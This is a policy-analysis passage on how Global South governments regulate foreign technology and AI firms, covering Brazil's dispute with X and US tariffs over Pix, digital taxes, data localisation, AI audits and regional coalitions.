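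India's UPI payment system is public, but in late 2025 PhonePe, which Walmart controls, handled about 46 percent of its payments and Google Pay about 35 percent. In 2020 the company that runs UPI announced that no app could handle more than 30 percent. It has extended the deadline twice, most recently to 31 December 2026. To comply at those shares, the two apps would have to lose 21 percent of all payments, and the smaller apps would have to grow from 19 percent to 40. UPI handles roughly 20 billion payments a month, so people would have to make more than 4 billion of them with a different app. Enforcing the cap would annoy many users in order to fix a problem most of them have not noticed.

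Concentration does less harm in Indian payment apps than in the cloud business. A user can switch apps in a few minutes and keep her bank account, so neither of the two leading companies could charge her much. Both still gain a good record of what Indians buy, and customers for loans and insurance. The same pattern could hold under proposals for a public AI service with private products on top. Google's chatbot might well become the most popular product, but users could easily leave it.

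### Brazil's orders to Meta and X

Brazil has set conditions on how Meta trains AI. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' public posts for training, and Meta responded by switching off its generative AI tools in the country. On 30 August the authority lifted the ban and let the training go ahead, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier to object and leave out the posts of people under 18. This was a real concession, though probably few people filled in the objection form.

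Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block X, Elon Musk's social network. Moraes had told X to suspend accounts as part of a criminal investigation. According to the Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026), people were using X to publish police officers' personal data and threaten the officers and their families. X refused and closed its Brazilian office, alleging that Moraes had threatened to arrest its representative. Brazilian law requires a foreign company to have a legal representative in the country, and X would not name a new one.

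A panel of five judges unanimously upheld the block on X. Moraes also had about $3.3 million taken from the Brazilian bank accounts of X and of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company. X then named a representative, suspended the user accounts Moraes had ordered it to block and paid about $5 million in fines. Brazilians regained access to X on 8 October, after 39 days.

The state clearly won, but some supporters of regulation would dislike its methods. Moraes issued many of his orders confidentially and threatened ordinary Brazilians with fines of about $9,000 a day for reaching X through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location.

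Brazil's Congress has been less effective against the companies. In 2023 Google put a link on its Brazilian search page attacking a bill on platforms' responsibility for content, and the lower house postponed the vote and later shelved the bill. In September 2025 the government proposed a new unit in CADE, the competition authority, that could impose special duties on the largest platforms. In January 2026 CADE used its existing powers to order Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. Meta exempted Brazilian numbers while contesting the order.

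### Washington's answer

X fought Brazil alone in 2024 and lost, but by 2025 American companies had a president ready to take up their complaints. In July of that year, Donald Trump put a 50 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods. Forty percentage points of it were punishment for the prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's former president, according to The Star's *Trump administration proposes 25% tariff to punish Brazil over trade practices* (2026). The US Supreme Court struck down those duties in February 2026.

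The administration could also use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) retaliate against foreign practices that it finds unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. On 15 July 2025, the USTR opened an investigation of Brazil covering six subjects, including digital trade, ethanol and illegal deforestation.

USTR's digital findings of June 2026 were narrower than the original complaint. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists two, one on the secret court orders to X, Meta and Google and the other on the rules of Pix. USTR made no finding on the Brazilian Supreme Court's June 2025 ruling that widened platforms' liability for what their users post, or on Brazil's limits on sending personal data abroad.

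Brazil's central bank launched Pix, the country's counterpart to UPI, in 2020. It runs the system and regulates its competitors. Financial institutions with more than 500,000 accounts must offer Pix and display it at least as prominently as rival services. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements estimated in 2022 that accepting Pix cost a merchant about 0.2 percent of a sale, against 2.2 percent for a credit card. When a customer uses Pix instead of a credit card, Visa and Mastercard are among the companies that lose fees.

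The Government of Brazil replied that Pix is open to foreign companies on equal terms, that Google Pay had been the largest provider of one kind of Pix service, and that the US Federal Reserve also runs an instant payment system. These points are relevant, but the Federal Reserve, unlike Brazil's central bank, does not require large banks to join its system. A central bank that writes the rules for its own competitors also has a conflict of interest. On the court orders, Brazil replied that penalties for ignoring a judge are normal and that the law treats Brazilian platforms the same way.

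On 15 July 2026 the United States imposed a 25 percent tariff on most Brazilian goods. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer accused Brazil of "punishing U.S. technology companies for refusing to censor political speech" (USTR, 2026). USTR's *Fact Sheet* lists exemptions for beef, orange juice, aircraft and energy, which American buyers want. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva responded that nobody would make Brazil change Pix (Correio do Brasil, *Lula responde ao ‘tarifaço’ de Trump e garante apoio ao PIX*, 2026). His government also said it would use a law that allows retaliation (Diário Gaúcho, *Após tarifaço, Brasil defende Pix, rebate justificativas dos EUA*, 2026).

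The dispute is still growing. On 25 November, six days after a new American rule required licences for AI chips going to Brazil, USTR proposed a 10 percent tariff on Brazilian aircraft and higher duties on sugar. *Brazil Sees Big Tech Motive in US Jet Tariff* (Santos, 2026) reports that Brazil's government sees the proposal as pressure over its rules for technology companies, Pix and minerals. The government vowed not to yield "to this type of threat", according to Radar Digital's *US proposes new tariffs and Brazil denounces pressure over Pix* (2026). USTR will hold a hearing on 14 January 2027.

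Brazil's digital rules were not Washington's only motive for the tariffs. American ethanol exports to Brazil fell from $761 million in 2018 to $96 million in 2025, and farmers would have complained even if Pix had never existed. But the tariffs fall on people who have nothing to do with the digital rules, such as machinery makers, and a government considering a rule for a technology company now has to think of them too.

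### Digital taxes and two trade deals

Foreign technology companies often book their profits in places like Ireland, so some governments tax their local sales instead. Since December 2024 Kenya has treated 10 percent of a foreign digital company's Kenyan sales as profit and taxed that profit at 30 percent, which comes to 3 percent of sales. The tax would bring in 7 shillings on the 234 shillings that the Swahili assistant's maker pays its model supplier for each customer.

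American officials object that such taxes ignore profits and fall mostly on American companies. Both points have some force. A company that makes a profit of 5 shillings on every 100 shillings of sales would lose 60 percent of that profit to a 3 percent tax. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum entitled "Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties", which presents American companies as the victims of extraction. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations.

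India taxed online advertising from 2016 and other online sales from 2020. In response, the United States threatened tariffs on about $119 million of Indian goods. India dropped the second tax in August 2024 and the first in April 2025, during trade talks, but it still faced American tariffs of 50 percent by the end of August 2025. Brazil never adopted such a tax, and the first Trump administration's investigation of Brazil ended without action in 2021, according to Mondaq's *USTR Launches Brazil 301 Investigation, Requests Comments*. Canada, a rich country, also gave way, cancelling its tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks.

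In an October 2025 trade agreement with the United States, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and not to make American social media and cloud companies pay into a domestic fund. It also agreed not to demand source code as a condition of doing business, and to consult Washington before making certain digital trade agreements with other countries. The source-code clause could make it harder for Malaysian regulators to inspect AI systems, depending on its exceptions.

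Indonesia agreed in July 2025 to recognise the United States as a safe destination for personal data and to remove the customs categories it had created for software and other digital goods. It had never charged duties under those categories, so it gave up the option of taxing these goods later. The two countries signed the full agreement on 19 February 2026. The next day, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce.

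Malaysia had still not ratified its pact with the United States in June 2026, and trade between the two countries had grown by 10.1 percent in the first four months of the year, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). In July the United States put new tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 economies, and Malaysia got the lowest rate, 10 percent, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026).

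Malaysia's small tariff advantage is insecure because it depends on promised labour reforms, and a separate American investigation of excess industrial capacity could raise the rate (Yusof 2026, *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*). In November the investigation led to proposed tariffs of 15 to 40 percent on 14 economies, 12 of them in Asia, according to Williams (2026), *US Section 301 Tariffs on Asia Explained, Up to 35%*. A country that gives up a digital rule in exchange for a lower tariff may therefore lose the rule permanently but keep the lower tariff for only a few months.

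### What data localisation secures

Data localisation means requiring companies to keep data inside the country. The weakest rules require only a local copy, stricter ones forbid storing the data anywhere else, and the strictest also require companies to process it in the country.

In April 2018, India's central bank gave companies six months to start storing payment data only in India. It later explained that they could process a payment abroad if they deleted the foreign copy and brought the data back within a day. American card companies and two US senators objected, but the rule is still in force. In 2021 the central bank barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking new Indian customers until they complied. The ban on Mastercard lasted almost a year.

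Localisation lets Indian investigators demand records without asking a foreign court. It also helps customers if a supplier leaves, provided they have their own copy of the data.

Storing data locally does little to keep it from the American government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant can demand data that an American company controls, wherever the server is. They can therefore obtain readable files from a data centre that Amazon runs in Mumbai, unless only the customer can decrypt them. Local storage also makes surveillance easier for a country's own police, which is why human rights groups often oppose it.

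AI weakens rules about where data is stored. If a Nairobi clinic stores its notes in Kenya but sends them to a model in Virginia for checking, a local storage rule changes little. Kenya could also require the supplier to run its model in the country. OpenAI or Google might do that for India, but if Malawi required it, they would probably give up their customers there instead. And once a company has trained a model on Kenyan data, returning the files does not remove what the model has learned from them.

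Strict rules on where data is stored can also hinder African suppliers. In 2017 Rwanda fined the local subsidiary of MTN, a South African phone company, about $8.5 million for keeping customer data in Uganda. If every African country required local storage, Cassava would need a data centre in each one to serve the whole continent.

### An algorithm with nobody to answer for it

To enforce a rule, a government also needs someone it can hold responsible. Brazil blocked X partly because the company had no representative a judge could summon. This problem is worse with AI systems, which often have several makers in different countries.

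Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, found fewer than twenty published audits or assessments of working AI systems in the Global South over ten years, although researchers have counted 234 algorithms in Latin American public services alone. They describe a country that hosts none of the computers, holds none of the documents and accounts for a small share of the supplier's sales. If a system harms children there, the developer and the agency that uses it can each blame the other or whoever trained the underlying model, and both may be right.

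The most detailed case is a child-welfare system in an unnamed South American country, developed with help from a university centre on another continent. Every month it scores 3.9 million children on 280 variables and flags the highest-scoring 5 percent for local offices. Its makers reported an accuracy measure of 0.94 out of 1, but that number mainly reflects how easily the model recognises the great majority of children who are in no danger.

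The system predicts which children will enter a programme that separates them from their families, which happens to about 3 children in 1,000. If that rate holds throughout, about 11,700 of the 3.9 million will be separated. The system flags 195,000 children, including about 8,500 (73 percent) of those 11,700, and misses about 3,200. About 96 of every 100 flags are for children who will not be separated. A caseworker who had heard only the 0.94 figure would trust the system far too much. It also scores children aged 16 and 17, although its makers left them out of the training data.

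Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, delivered these findings in March 2020, but the institutions that had ordered the audit never published them. This somewhat weakens the colonial reading. The auditors had the data and local courts had jurisdiction over the ministry, so the obstacle in this case was local officials and their funder rather than a foreign company. In Buenos Aires, by contrast, a court ordered an examination of the city's facial recognition system. The examination found that the system had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the courts declared the system unconstitutional. A government agency that uses a foreign system is usually the easiest party to sue.

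Eticas sells audits, so it stands to gain if funders and ministries have to buy them. But its main suggestion does not depend on a strong regulator, because a ministry or donor can write the right to audit, and a duty to publish the results, into the contract before it pays. Such terms matter more as suppliers offer AI cheaply. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and other programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the money, but worry that many services will rest on one company's model and on tests it designed.

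### Why some rules held

| Rule | Who made it | Main opponents | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's ban on Free Basics | Telecoms regulator | Facebook | Held |
| India's storage rule for payment data | Central bank | Card companies, US senators | Held |
| Brazil's orders to X | Supreme Court | X, later Washington | X obeyed; US tariffs followed |
| Brazil's Pix rules | Central bank | Washington | Unchanged; US tariffs followed |
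| India's digital taxes | Government and parliament | Washington | Repealed |
| Malaysia's freedom to tax digital services | Government | Washington | Signed away in a pact unratified in June |
| Indonesia's customs categories for digital goods | Finance ministry | Washington | Signed away |

Courts, central banks and regulators with some independence made the rules that lasted, while governments gave up rules that their trade negotiators could bargain away. Lula could not have promised Washington to reverse a Supreme Court order, but a finance minister can drop a tax in the next budget.

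Governments can also defend a rule more easily if many people already use what it protects. Brazilians made 76 billion Pix payments between January and October 2026, or about 250 million a day, according to Radar Digital, and any president who weakened the system would face public complaints. By contrast, hardly any Indonesians knew that their country had customs categories for software.

Exposure to American trade only partly explains these governments' choices. In 2024 Malaysia's exports to the United States were worth about 10 percent of its national output, so its caution is easy to understand. But the figure was about 2 percent for both Brazil and Indonesia, and they made opposite choices. Tariffs threatened jobs in Indonesia's clothing and shoe factories, which compete with Vietnam's for the same American orders. In Brazil, Trump had tied his tariffs to Bolsonaro's trial, so giving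 way would have looked like letting a foreign president decide a criminal case.

The strongest rules in the table come from countries with more than 200 million people. Nigeria, which is about as large, fined Meta $220 million in 2024. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram, but it stayed. Smaller states have won too. Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin to delete iris scans, but Worldcoin was a young company with no government defending it. No small country has held out against the US government in a comparable case. Seven well-known cases are weak evidence for a theory, and nobody can count the rules that ministers never proposed because they feared the reaction.

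### Acting together

Small countries could try to form a large market by making rules jointly. The European Union does this, and companies often follow its rules in other countries too.

The African Union, whose 55 members have about 1.5 billion people, adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. It covers data protection, jobs, the environmental costs of AI, and threats to African languages and values. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the strategy as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding agreement later. That could take a long time. The Union's 2014 convention on cybersecurity and personal data took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force.

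Okolo and Raji report that 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. Four Nigerian AI bills, since merged, passed their second reading in the lower house in December 2024. A Kenyan bill would license people who work in robotics and AI, but critics think it is too narrow and hard to enforce. A company facing 13 different policies and no common regulator has little reason to change its product for any of them.

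BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and Indonesia, has more economic weight, but its members have less in common. At their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025, its leaders endorsed each country's right to regulate AI within its borders and called for the United Nations to lead on international rules. Trump threatened an extra 10 percent tariff on countries that sided with the group's "Anti-American policies". Indonesia agreed on its digital concessions with Washington sixteen days after the summit opened. China is unlikely to support strict rules on suppliers because it has its own AI companies to protect.

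The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, first met in Geneva in July 2026. It is a forum for discussion and cannot bind governments or companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Poorer countries also wanted different things. In their speeches at the General Assembly in September, some asked for control over data and others for cheaper access.

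Two coalitions of civil society groups took a harder line. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) argues that AI has strengthened "neocolonial structures of development" and that the emerging order lacks legitimacy. It has five demands:

- an end to "AI extractivism", the taking of labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South;
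- common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate agreements under which the countries that have done and gained most carry more of the cost;
- an end to corporate impunity along the AI supply chain;
- rules on data that share its benefits fairly between countries;
- investment in public compute for the whole world.

The last demand is the easiest to price. A levy of 0.1 percent on the nearly trillion dollars of yearly AI investment would raise about $1 billion a year, enough for 25,000 chips at $40,000 each. But the United States would have to agree to the levy, because most of that spending takes place there, and this seems very unlikely after the fight over digital taxes.

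Governments in the Global South can buy AI systems jointly without American consent. If 20 African health ministries agreed to buy only systems that independent auditors could inspect, and to publish every audit, a supplier that refused would lose 20 customers instead of one. Each ministry would use an ordinary contract, which its own courts could enforce if the supplier had an office or assets in the country. The agreement would still be fragile, because a supplier could offer a free system to the first ministry that withdrew.
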